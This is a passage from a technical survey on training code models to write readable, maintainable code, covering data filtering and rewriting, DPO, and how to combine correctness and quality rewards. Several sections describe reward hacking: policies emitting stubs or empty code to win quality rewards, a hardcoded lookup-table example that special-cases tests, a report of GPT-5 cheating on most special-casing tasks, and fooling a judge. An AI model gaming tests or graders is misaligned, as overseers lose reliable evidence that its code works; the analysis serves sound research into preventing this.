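Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, tried filters that are closer to readability. They continued training Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the same Python collection. Removing files with a Pylint score below 7 out of 10 discarded about a third of them and raised the HumanEval score by a little over one point. Filtering by a larger Llama model's grades on ten criteria, including readability and naming, added less than a point over the Pylint filter. The researchers didn't measure whether the trained model's own code became more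 readable.

Filters can also discard hard problems. Their solutions tend to be longer and have more branches, so a threshold on almost any quality score will remove more of them. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), which describes 1.4 million preference pairs for a code model, dropped a question if a reward model gave even its best answer a low score. That removes badly worded questions, but probably also some that the available models couldn't answer well. Meta ran into this problem with judge-filtered data for Llama 3. Keeping the best solution to each problem, however low its score, would avoid losing hard problems.

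### Rewriting examples instead of discarding them

Another option is to keep the problem and improve the solution. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) does this in 15 languages. A model scores each file from 0 to 10, and files that score 6 or less are rewritten. The rewrite may add documentation or tests, or make the style more standard.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues had introduced a version of this for contest programs in *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (2023). GPT-3.5 gave the variables descriptive names, then split the program into smaller functions, then added a plan in ordinary language at the top. The researchers tested each rewritten program and, if it failed, tried again up to five times. This worked for 94% of 98,582 programs in one collection. GPT-3.5 solved only about half of the problems when it wrote solutions from scratch.

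They fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on each version of a second collection, APPS, and measured how many introductory problems it solved at the first attempt:

| Training programs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 18.7% |
| Renamed variables | 19.2% |
| Renamed and split into functions | 22.7% |
| Renamed, split and with a plan | 22.1% |
| Written from scratch by GPT-3.5 | 21.1% |

Splitting programs into functions helped much more than renaming variables. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on tidier code can help a model solve more problems, but it doesn't show whether the model writes tidier code, because the researchers scored its programs only on correctness.

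Rewriting can also introduce bugs that the tests miss. The introductory problems in the APPS training data had a median of one test. A rewritten postage program could pass a single test at 5 kg and still charge the wrong price at exactly 2 kg.

Fujii and colleagues found that rewriting helped far more than filtering. Rewriting the files to follow Google's Python style guide raised the HumanEval score by 7 to 9 points. A further pass, which made each file self-contained and replaced slow algorithms, added 5 to 6 points. A larger model did the rewriting, so some of this gain may come from its knowledge of algorithms.

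The style-guide version lowered the MBPP score by about 10 points because the trained model gave functions standard names, while the tests called them by other names. The researchers dropped MBPP from their evaluation, but the failures suggest that the model had learned the new naming style.

### Training data with the smells removed

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, measured the quality of the generated code. They ran SonarQube, SonarSource's analyser, on about 450,000 Python functions and found 203,180 code smells. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 then rewrote the affected code, following step-by-step instructions for each type of smell, and removed 91.6% of the smells.

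The researchers checked the rewrites on 50 projects with working tests, and 91.3% of the rewrites passed. Deleting commented-out code never caused a failure, but more than a quarter of the rewrites of long parameter lists failed, perhaps because other code calls those functions. If the 50 projects are typical, about 9% of the rewrites in the training data are faulty.

They fine-tuned three models on the original functions and, separately, on the cleaned ones. Each model then wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions. The table gives the number of smells SonarQube found in them:

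| Model | Before fine-tuning | After original data | After cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

This is good evidence that models copy the code smells in their training data. Cleaning the data didn't reduce correctness. On a test where the models filled in one missing line, Qwen's success rate was 81.6% before fine-tuning, 78.7% after fine-tuning on the original data and 88.3% after fine-tuning on the cleaned data.

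It is less clear that the code became easier to read. Qwen produced 100 fewer smells after fine-tuning, but breaches of naming conventions accounted for 80 of that reduction. The paper's example of such a convention requires function names to have at least three characters and no capitals, so an uninformative name like `xyz` would pass. The researchers also counted the smells with SonarQube, the same analyser they had used to guide the cleaning. Two of them checked a sample of the cleaned training data by hand and judged that only 61% of the overly complex functions had been fixed, whereas SonarQube's count for the whole dataset implied 93%.

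Ten experienced developers preferred smell-free code in a preliminary survey. They accepted 83.3% of the clean snippets as they were and wanted to refactor 76.7% of the snippets with smells. However, they had just read a description of each smell, and the snippets didn't come from the fine-tuned models.

### Direct preference optimisation

Fine-tuning on good examples never shows the model what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected program for the same prompt. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference optimisation, the family of methods that DPO belongs to, as standard for code models. DPO has the same loss as the reward models in the section on developer preferences, but calculates the gap from the policy's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a separate reward model:

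loss = ln(1 + e^(−gap))

gap = β × [ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) / p₀(B))]

- A is the preferred program and B the rejected one.
- p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the policy currently gives to the two programs.
- p₀(A) and p₀(B) are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the policy, made before DPO began. Dividing by them means that only changes since then affect the loss.
- β sets how much a change in probability counts. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the frozen copy to produce the same gap.

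Suppose A is the postage program with a table, B is the one with surcharges, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the table program becomes twice as likely and the surcharge program half as likely, the gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss would be the same if the table program became half as likely and the surcharge program became an eighth as likely. The policy would then write the preferred program less often, and the lost probability would go to programs that nobody had compared.

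In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train small code models on correctness and efficiency pairs. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected programs, even in models already fine-tuned on the preferred ones.

### Pairs in which both programs pass

Yin and colleagues also built quality pairs from 120,833 contest solutions that passed all their tests. They paired solutions that had a Pylint finding with solutions that had none, the most complex solution to a problem with the least complex, and the longest with the shortest. They then trained six models by fine-tuning on the preferred programs, by DPO, or by fine-tuning followed by DPO. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the shares of passing solutions that met each criterion were:

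| Criterion | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Pylint smells | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Less complex than the reference solution | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Shorter than the reference solution | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

Imitating the preferred programs produced most of the improvement. The researchers recommend adding DPO for complexity and length, where the best possible program is unknown. Adding DPO helped all six models on length. The case for using it on complexity is weaker, because the share of passing solutions that were simpler than the reference rose for only three models, and five of the six solved fewer problems with simple code.

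The study measured the quality of generated code with the same kinds of metrics that had labelled the pairs, and no developer read the results. Pairs labelled by complexity probably also teach the model to write shorter programs, since programs with more branches are usually longer. If the tests don't cover parcels above 30 kg, a postage program without its weight check would be preferred over one that has it. Pairing programs of similar length would reduce this problem.

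A program and its cleaned version would make a better-controlled pair, because they solve the problem in the same way. Plain DPO may work poorly on such pairs. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that the two programs in a pair often share most of their tokens, and changes the loss to focus on the tokens that cause a functional error. The same approach might work for badly chosen names.

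*Mellum* (2025) describes using DPO on a production model that completes code in an editor. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still wrote verbose, hard-to-read code and sometimes filled empty methods with placeholders. The researchers sampled several completions for the same input, had a judge score them, and trained the model on the good and bad ones. They report that completions became more compact and readable. But they had also cut long examples into shorter snippets, so the training partly targeted brevity. Kadam also trained models on pairs of passing programs, with the program that had fewer findings marked as preferred.

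### What reinforcement learning can add

A fixed dataset can correct only the faults it covers. If a policy often writes prices as sums of surcharges and no rejected program does so, DPO does little directly to reduce that habit. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own programs, so a common habit will appear among them, although the reward still has to detect it. The scored programs also change as the policy does, whereas pairs collected at the start may show faults that it no longer has. *Mellum* samples its pairs from the model itself, which gives some of the same benefit, and repeating this after each round of training would give more.

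A policy rewarded for a quality score may learn to write useless programs that score well, like the empty unit tests in the section on linters. A filter that uses the same flawed score can only choose among programs that already exist. When the signal is as crude as a linter score, using it to select or rewrite data is therefore safer than using it as a reward.

### Steering a model without changing its weights

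Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, avoid training altogether. They change the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text:

1. They give the model pairs of code snippets that differ in one property: the density of comments, the quality of names or cyclomatic complexity.
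2. They subtract the hidden states for the worse snippet from those for the better one, and find the main direction in which these differences vary. They keep the three properties' directions at right angles so that they interfere less with one another.
3. When the model is in use, they add each direction to its hidden states, multiplied by a chosen strength.

A developer who wants more comments can raise one strength setting without retraining. This flexibility suits a property that people barely agree on, as Mokhova and colleagues found.

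The evidence that steering makes code more readable is weak. In three models with 13 to 14 billion parameters, it improved answers to questions such as whether a snippet had a high comment density. It also raised the probability the models assigned to existing "readable" snippets relative to "unreadable" ones. Neither test had developers reading new programs. In the paper's example of good commenting, the comment restates what a single line of code does, so the model may have learned to add comments whether or not they help. Stronger steering made the models worse at picking the correct program out of four, although the drop was under 1% at the strengths the researchers highlight.

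## Combining correctness and quality in one reward

Researchers who want a model to write code that both works and reads well have to combine at least two scores into a single reward for each program. If the scores are combined badly, a tidy program that does nothing can get a higher reward than an untidy one that works.

### Adding the scores with fixed weights

The usual rule is a weighted sum:

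reward = w₁ × format + w₂ × correctness + w₃ × quality

Robeyns and Aitchison, for example, used weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the policy answers the postage task with a stub, which has the right function names but no working content:

```python
def postage(weight):
    raise NotImplementedError

def return_postage(weight):
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The stub has the right format and fails every test. If the analysers find no fault with it, its quality is 1. Compare it with a program that passes every test but has a quality score of 0.25:

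stub: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70

correct program: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

A correct program earns 0.5 plus half its quality score, so the stub earns a higher reward whenever that score is below 0.4. Under the formula 1/(1 + W) from the section on linters, just two low-severity findings lower a working program's quality score to 0.33.

More generally, the stub beats a correct program whose quality is below 1 − w₂/w₃. This can't happen if correctness has at least as much weight as quality. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which trains models on less common programming languages, follows this principle by multiplying its score for code that compiles and has a good structure by a factor below 1, so that the tests carry the most weight.

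Partly correct programs can still earn less than the stub, though. With the last two weights swapped, the stub earns 0.50, while a program that passes 40% of the tests with a quality of 0.25 earns 0.475. On a hard problem, a policy may have to generate many such programs before it finds one that works.

A policy may also optimise for the easier goal even when that goal has less weight. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for the right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and a clear change appeared only at 0.25.

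### Paying for quality only when the tests pass

A correctness gate removes the stub's advantage by withholding the quality reward from code that fails:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality, if the program passes every test

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness, otherwise

The table applies both rules to a group of four samples and gives the resulting GRPO advantages. All four samples have the right format, but the last one charges the wrong price at exactly 2 kg.

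| Sample | Tests passed | Quality | Weighted sum | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | 0% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.47 |
| Correct but untidy | 100% | 0.25 | 0.625 | −1.49 | 0.625 | 0.59 |
| Correct and tidier | 100% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Wrong boundary | 80% | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.44 | −0.31 |

With the weighted sum, the update makes the stub slightly more likely and lowers the probability of the untidy working program more than that of any other program. With the gate, the update makes both working programs more likely, with a larger increase for the tidier one.

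Masud and colleagues recommend this approach in their survey. They advise researchers to use learned preference scores only for secondary goals, to make those scores depend on successful execution where possible, and to avoid sums in which a high preference score can make up for failed tests.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a code model for the quality of its reasoning as well as for passing tests. When the two rewards were simply added, the reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, while the model's coding stopped improving. When the reasoning reward was given only for code that passed the tests, the reasoning score rose slowly and coding improved steadily. The experiment didn't test readability rewards, but a judge's readability score could inflate in the same way.

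Fan and colleagues also tried a soft gate, which multiplies the extra reward by the share of tests passed. It did better than no gate but worse than the strict gate, perhaps partly because it can still reward a program that fails some tests more than one that passes them all. In the postage example, the program with the wrong boundary would earn 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64 under the soft gate, slightly more than the untidy program that passes everything.

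A strict gate gives no reward for quality when every sample fails, which is a drawback on hard problems. This can happen often. In one training run by Ouyang and colleagues, with ten samples per prompt, the reward from tests stayed near zero throughout. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) criticizes all-or-nothing test rewards for the same reason and gives partial credit instead.

A single passing sample in a group doesn't teach the policy about quality either. If one program in a group of four passes and the other three earn the same low reward, the passing one gets an advantage of 1.73 whether its quality is 0.25 or 1. The policy therefore learns about quality mainly from problems it already solves more than once per group.

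The correctness reward can also be made conditional on other properties of the code. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) sets the reward to the share of tests a program passes if the program meets certain constraints on its algorithm, and to zero otherwise. If the constraint were a readability rule, a working program with one overlong function would earn as little as a stub, so this approach might suit firm requirements but not matters of taste.

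### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds the scores and then compares the totals within the group. The score that varies more among the samples therefore has more influence than its weight suggests. In the postage group, the standard deviation is 0.41 for correctness and 0.27 for quality. The weights make quality 1.67 times as important as correctness, but in practice it counts only 1.1 times as much.

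Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each score before adding:

advantage = w₂ × (correctness − mean correctness) / standard deviation of correctness + w₃ × (quality − mean quality) / standard deviation of quality

Format has a similar term, which is zero here because all four samples have the right format. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts without changing their order.

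GDPO keeps information that GRPO loses. When a group has two samples and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the better sample the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for scoring higher on both. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. In a task that required a fixed output format, the resulting model never used the format correctly, compared with 76% of the time for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

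Separate normalisation doesn't replace a gate, and in the postage group it makes the problem worse:

| Sample | Separate normalisation | Separate normalisation with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | 0.29 | −0.96 |
| Correct but untidy | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| Correct and tidier | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Wrong boundary | −0.04 | −0.38 |

Without the gate, the stub now has the highest advantage, because the method gives each weight its full effect and these weights favour quality over correctness.

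Liu and colleagues' maths experiment also supports using both. The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, and how often its answers exceeded the length limit. With the gate, the model received the length reward only for correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
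| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO with a gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO with a gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination improved on the original accuracy. The gate also made the limit less strict, since being short no longer increased the reward for a wrong answer.

Normalising correctness and quality separately can amplify noise in the quality scores. If a judge scores four programs between 0.80 and 0.82, normalisation stretches that range to the same scale as the difference between passing and failing. If the two rewards were summed before normalisation, the range would hardly matter unless all four programs had the same test results.

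### Setting a minimum pass rate

With all these rules, someone still has to decide how much quality is worth relative to correctness. An alternative is to decide what share of programs must work and let training find the weight. If researchers require a pass rate of 90%, the reward is

reward = quality − λ × failure

where failure is 1 for a program that fails its tests and 0 for one that passes. After each batch, training adjusts λ:

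new λ = old λ + step size × (share of programs that failed − 0.10)

λ can't go below 0. It rises while too many programs fail and falls once enough of them work.

The starting value of λ should be high, because the policy could learn to write stubs while λ is low. When λ is 0, the stub earns 1 and the correct but untidy program earns 0.25. The correct program earns more than the stub only when λ passes 0.75. If λ starts at 0, with a step size of 0.1 and a steady failure rate of 40%, it rises by 0.03 per batch and takes 25 batches to reach 0.75.

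*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to GRPO. It keeps the weights adding up to 1 and normalises each component separately, because otherwise raising the penalty for one constraint also changes the influence of all the others. In a simple grid game, a driving benchmark and a maths task, the adapted method kept closer to the set limits while performing the main task as well as before or better. No published work seems to have tested it on code quality. Masud and colleagues recommend treating correctness as a constraint, but the work they reviewed did so only implicitly, for example by using test results to filter training data.

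The minimum applies to average correctness, not to each program, so a policy with a 90% target could write stubs for the hardest tenth of its problems and still meet it. If the target is out of reach, for example because the policy can solve only half of the training problems, λ keeps growing until quality hardly counts.

### REAL, a sum of tests and type checks

The fullest experiment with a combined reward for maintainability is REAL, the framework from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (May 2025). Its researchers used a weighted sum of correctness and quality rewards. When they rewarded only quality in early runs on a dataset of security problems, the policy learned to write empty code or nothing but comments, in which a detector has no faults to find. Kadam cites a similar result for a metric, the Maintainability Index, on which practically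 empty output scored a perfect 100.

REAL's maintainability detector is the type checker MyPy. In the paper's example, a function that converts temperatures declares its input to be text and then does arithmetic on it. MyPy reports the impossible arithmetic, and also that the function doesn't declare what type it returns. The quality reward is 1 if MyPy finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

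reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

or −1 if the code doesn't run. The paper describes the two scores as averaged, which makes α 0.5. A function that runs, has correct annotations and always returns 0 could therefore earn 0.5, the same as a fully correct program with one missing annotation. But a program that satisfies both checks earns 1, so a policy that can write such programs has a reason to do so.

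The researchers filtered and checked programming problems from APPS to make APPS+, a set with 2,038 training problems and 519 test problems. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. To measure the effect of each part of the reward, they also trained each model with rewards based on tests alone and on quality alone. The fine-tuned models in the table were instead trained to imitate well-annotated solutions.

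| Model | Training | Passes all tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B | Fine-tuning | 22.7% | 74.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | Both rewards | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3B | None | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| 3B | Fine-tuning | 45.9% | 81.9% | 40.5% |
| 3B | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
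| 3B | Quality only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| 3B | Both rewards | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7B | None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B | Fine-tuning | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| 7B | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B | Both rewards | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality reward alone, the smallest model's code passed MyPy on all but one of the 519 problems but solved only 23 of them, down from 102 before training. The largest model, at 7B parameters, lost 2.5 percentage points of correctness with the same reward. One plausible explanation is that the 7B model usually started with working code and could add annotations without changing the logic, while the smallest model rarely had working code and so had fewer correct solutions to lose by writing something trivial.

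The combined reward gave the best joint result at every model size, and at 7B it did not reduce correctness. Training on tests alone barely changed the share of programs that pass MyPy, which confirms that tests do not reward a policy for writing type annotations.

The researchers measured quality with the same detector that supplied the reward, so a rise from 16% to 92% shows that the policy learned to satisfy MyPy, but is much weaker evidence that its code became more maintainable. If a developer adds `w: float` and `-> int` to both functions in the surcharge version of the postage program, MyPy will accept it, but a price change will still take four edits. The low starting figures probably reflect how rarely these models write annotations unprompted, rather than how bad their code was. Asking the 7B model for maintainable code raised its MyPy pass rate only to 23%.

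### When the two goals help each other and when they conflict

REAL ran the same comparison on two sets of security problems, using detectors for unsafe code instead of MyPy. The table shows how adding the quality reward to the tests changed the share of problems solved.

| Problems | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+ (maintainability) | 25.0% → 30.6% | 56.1% → 55.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| SecCodePLT+ (security) | 73.2% → 58.5% | 76.8% → 73.8% | 78.0% → 75.6% |
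| SafeSQL (security) | 77.6% → 76.5% | 85.9% → 84.7% | 87.1% → 85.9% |

Each model's loss on SafeSQL is one problem out of 85. The only clear changes are in the smallest model, which gained on APPS+ and lost heavily on SecCodePLT+. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain why a quality reward sometimes hurts correctness, although small size seems to make the outcome less predictable. In Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment, too, only the smallest model lost correctness.

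How a quality reward affects correctness probably also depends on which qualities it rewards. Some type errors are bugs, so a policy that learns to avoid them will pass more tests. Adding a missing type annotation doesn't change how the program behaves. Security rules more often require extra code, such as checks on user input, and a weak model can get that code wrong.

Liu and colleagues found both patterns with a single reward. They trained a 7B model on programming problems with GDPO, rewarding it for the share of tests passed and for short correct answers, then added a third reward for code that runs without crashing. On one set of contest problems, the share of programs that crashed fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the share of tests passed stayed at about 66%. On TACO, crashes fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. The researchers didn't gate the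 third reward on correctness, so a program could earn it by catching every error and returning a wrong answer.

Conflicts between correctness and other qualities seem fairly uncommon in the wider literature. Kadam's review counted 561 reported improvements in readability, speed or security, by any kind of technique. Correctness also improved in 257 of them, stayed the same in 51, fell in 27 and varied between settings in 65. The other 161 had no reported correctness results and may well include more losses.

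The order in which a policy learns correctness and quality can make the two goals seem to conflict more than they do. In REAL's SafeSQL runs, the quality reward levelled off before the test reward did. In one example, the model first learned to pass user input to the database safely and only later corrected a query that used AND where the task required OR. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs, accuracy dropped while the model learned to write short answers and then recovered. Researchers who stopped such a run early would overestimate how much the quality reward reduces correctness.

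### Why a gate is only as good as its tests

A gate relies on the tests to identify programs that work. Suppose the tests for the postage task check only parcels of 1, 5 and 20 kg, and the prompt shows those examples. The policy could write this:

```python
def postage(weight):
    return {1: 5, 5: 8, 20: 14}[weight]

def return_postage(weight):
    return 2 * postage(weight)
```

The program passes every test but crashes on a 3 kg parcel. It is short, has no branches and probably has no findings, so it gets the full reward of 1 under the gated rule. A program that solves the real problem but has one low-severity finding gets 0.75. If the reward depended only on tests, the two would score the same. The quality reward therefore adds an incentive to special-case the tests, because code that skips the real problem is easy to keep clean.

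Current models do take such shortcuts. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect special-casing, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks.

Gaps in the tests also let through incorrect programs that aren't deliberate cheats. If no test includes a parcel above 30 kg, the gate rewards a policy for deleting the weight check, just as the Maintainability Index does. In Kadam's comparison, an analyser feedback loop with a gate on public tests still lost up to 9.9 percentage points on HumanEval+, which has more thorough tests.

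The best remedy is to test on inputs that the policy hasn't seen. Trying every half kilogram from 0.5 to 35 kg and comparing the prices with those of a trusted solution would catch both the special-cased program and the missing weight check. For tasks without a trusted solution, researchers could add a judge as a second gate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label answers to coding tasks as cheating if they hardcode the tests or otherwise pass them without solving the task. That study used the judge only to measure behaviour. If the judge were part of the reward, the policy could learn to fool it, for instance by spreading the special cases over several functions with sensible names.

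Tests can also be too narrow and reject good code. For example, if the quality reward had required passing the MBPP tests, Fujii and colleagues' model would not have received it for its conventionally named functions.

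## What leading developers report about rewarding code quality

Most of the training experiments described so far used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Companies that sell much larger coding models also say they train for code quality, usually in launch posts. These posts mix descriptions of training signals, evaluation results, customer testimonials, and general claims that the new model writes better code. A description of the training signal shows what a company tried to reward, but only an evaluation that separates quality from correctness can show whether the training worked.

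### Llama 3's style filter

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes an early attempt to reward code quality when selecting model-written answers for fine-tuning. Many answers mixed code with explanation, so the researchers couldn't always run the code. Instead, they had earlier versions of Llama 3 score each answer, with one point available for correctness and one for style, and kept only the answers that earned both.

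At first the filter lowered the model's benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many answers to hard prompts. For example, if a collection has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, and the judge accepts 90% of the easy answers but only 30% of the hard ones, 72 easy answers and 6 hard ones remain. The share of hard problems falls from 20% to about 8%. Meta's researchers revised some of the hardest answers until the judge accepted them. The benchmark scores measure correctness, so they can't be used to tell whether Llama 3's style improved.

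### OpenAI's Codex models

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented codex-1, a version of the o3 model for software engineering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, aiming for code that matches human style and developers' preferences about pull requests. This stated goal doesn't specify the reward signal, which could have come from a reward model, a judge with a rubric or something else. Each has different weaknesses that a policy could exploit.

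In VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*, OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos said that the model had learned to infer style from existing code, including the use of Oxford commas. This suggests that the standard varies with the project. *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview summary by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, also lists good pull-request descriptions and thorough tests among the things the model had to learn.

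OpenAI also claimed that codex-1 consistently writes cleaner patches than o3. As evidence, it showed each model's patch for one bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. OpenAI chose the example and gave no figures for how often developers preferred codex-1's patches.

Its successor, GPT-5-Codex, came with all four kinds of statement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it writes higher-quality code without long instructions about style. OpenAI trained it on tasks that included large refactors, which change a program's structure while keeping its behaviour, and evaluated it on refactoring tasks from established repositories. One of these tasks changes 232 files to pass a single variable through a program. Such tasks are closer to maintenance than most benchmarks, but they test whether a model can carry out a requested refactor, not whether its own code will need one.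 Experienced engineers also rated the model's review comments, but not its programs. In a testimonial, a technical lead at Cisco Meraki praised its "high-quality, fully tested code".

### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has published more about its training and clearly disclosed a reward for code quality. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) described a model trained to write clean, maintainable code, with less verbose output and fewer unnecessary `try`-`catch` blocks, which intercept errors. A longer research post on the same model described grading training tasks with rubrics for code quality as well as with tests. But the main benchmark in the launch post was SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tests, so its scores don't show what the rubrics contributed.

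SWE-1.6 started from the same pretrained network as SWE-1.5 and used about a hundred times as much computing power. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported that it no longer wrote unnecessary unit tests and documentation, as SWE-1.5 had, but that it had begun to overthink and to check its own work excessively. They attributed these new problems to large-scale reinforcement learning. SWE-1.5 had done better than they expected in blind votes by users of Windsurf, Cognition's code editor, and they attributed much of that to its speed. Such votes are therefore poor evidence about code quality.

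For SWE-1.7, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, wrote that the company's principles of good software engineering, previously used for evaluation, now entered training too. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gave an explicit reward for the following model:

reward = success − λ × cost

Success is 1 or 0, and λ depends on how much effort the user wants the model to use. If λ is 0.1 per dollar, successful attempts that cost $1 and $2 receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The second reward is lower even if the model spent the extra dollar tidying its code. The formula has no separate term for quality, so clean code can raise the reward only if it counts towards success or makes the work cheaper.

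### Penalties for "slop"

Cosine, a smaller company, gave the most specific list of quality signals. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) described reinforcement learning for a model called Lumen Outpost, with penalties for four faults:

- unnecessary branching, deep nesting and over-engineering
- new code that repeats what an existing function does
- unused variables, imports and logic
- departures from the conventions of the surrounding code

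Training also rewarded small patches and reuse of existing functions. Because Cosine graded each edit in the context of the surrounding codebase, the grader could in principle catch the island-delivery function that copies the whole price table. The training loop checked correctness, then quality, and combined the two. Cosine didn't say how it weighted them or whether code that fails its tests could still earn a reward for quality. Rewarding small patches could favour code that leaves out a weight check no test covers.

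Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from, on the Slop-Bench benchmark. Cosine also described this as a 28% improvement, which implies a rise from about 20% to 26%. The post doesn't compare Lumen Outpost with a version trained without the penalties.

Research inside large companies supports the same conclusion, but it isn't a disclosure about their products. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project by ETH Zurich and ByteDance's Seed team, describes a reward model built with human-designed rubrics for training software agents. The reward model targets the agent's intermediate steps more than the readability of its final code.

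| Date | Model | Kind of statement | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | Training signal | A judge's scores for correctness and style selected examples |
| May 2025 | codex-1 | Training signal, method unspecified | Reinforcement learning towards human style and pull-request preferences |
| May 2025 | codex-1 | General claim | Cleaner patches than o3, with one example |
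| Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Training signal, method unspecified | Training tasks included large refactors and code reviews |
| Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Evaluation | Refactoring tasks, and engineers' ratings of review comments |
| Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Testimonial | A technical lead at Cisco Meraki |
| Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | General claim | Higher-quality code without long style instructions |
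| Oct 2025 | SWE-1.5 | Training signal | Quality rubrics alongside tests |
| Oct 2025 | SWE-1.5 | General claim | Less verbose code, fewer needless error handlers |
| March 2026 | SWE-1.6 preview | General claim | Fewer unnecessary tests and documents |
| May 2026 | Lumen Outpost | Training signal | Penalties for complexity, duplication, dead code and unconventional code |
| May 2026 | Lumen Outpost | Evaluation | 5.6 points above its base model on Slop-Bench |
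| July 2026 | SWE-1.7 | General claim | Software-engineering principles now used in training |
| Sept 2026 | SWE-2 | Training signal | Success minus a cost penalty, with no separate quality term |

### The FrontierCode benchmark

Cognition has also built a code quality evaluation, FrontierCode, meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's change. The company worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote 150 tasks based on the repositories they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

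Tests check behaviour, and commands run the project's build and style checks. The model's own tests must fail on the original code, to show that they detect the problem. Other checks limit which files the model may change and by how much. A judge grades readability, design and adherence to the project's conventions. When a valid solution uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests, which avoids the naming failures that Fujii and colleagues had with MBPP.

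The maintainer labels each criterion a blocker, meaning a fault that would stop the change from being merged, or a non-blocker. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Suppose the island-delivery task had these criteria:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Builds on `postage` | Copies the table | Charges the wrong surcharge |
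|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island prices are correct | Blocker | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existing tests still pass | Blocker | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
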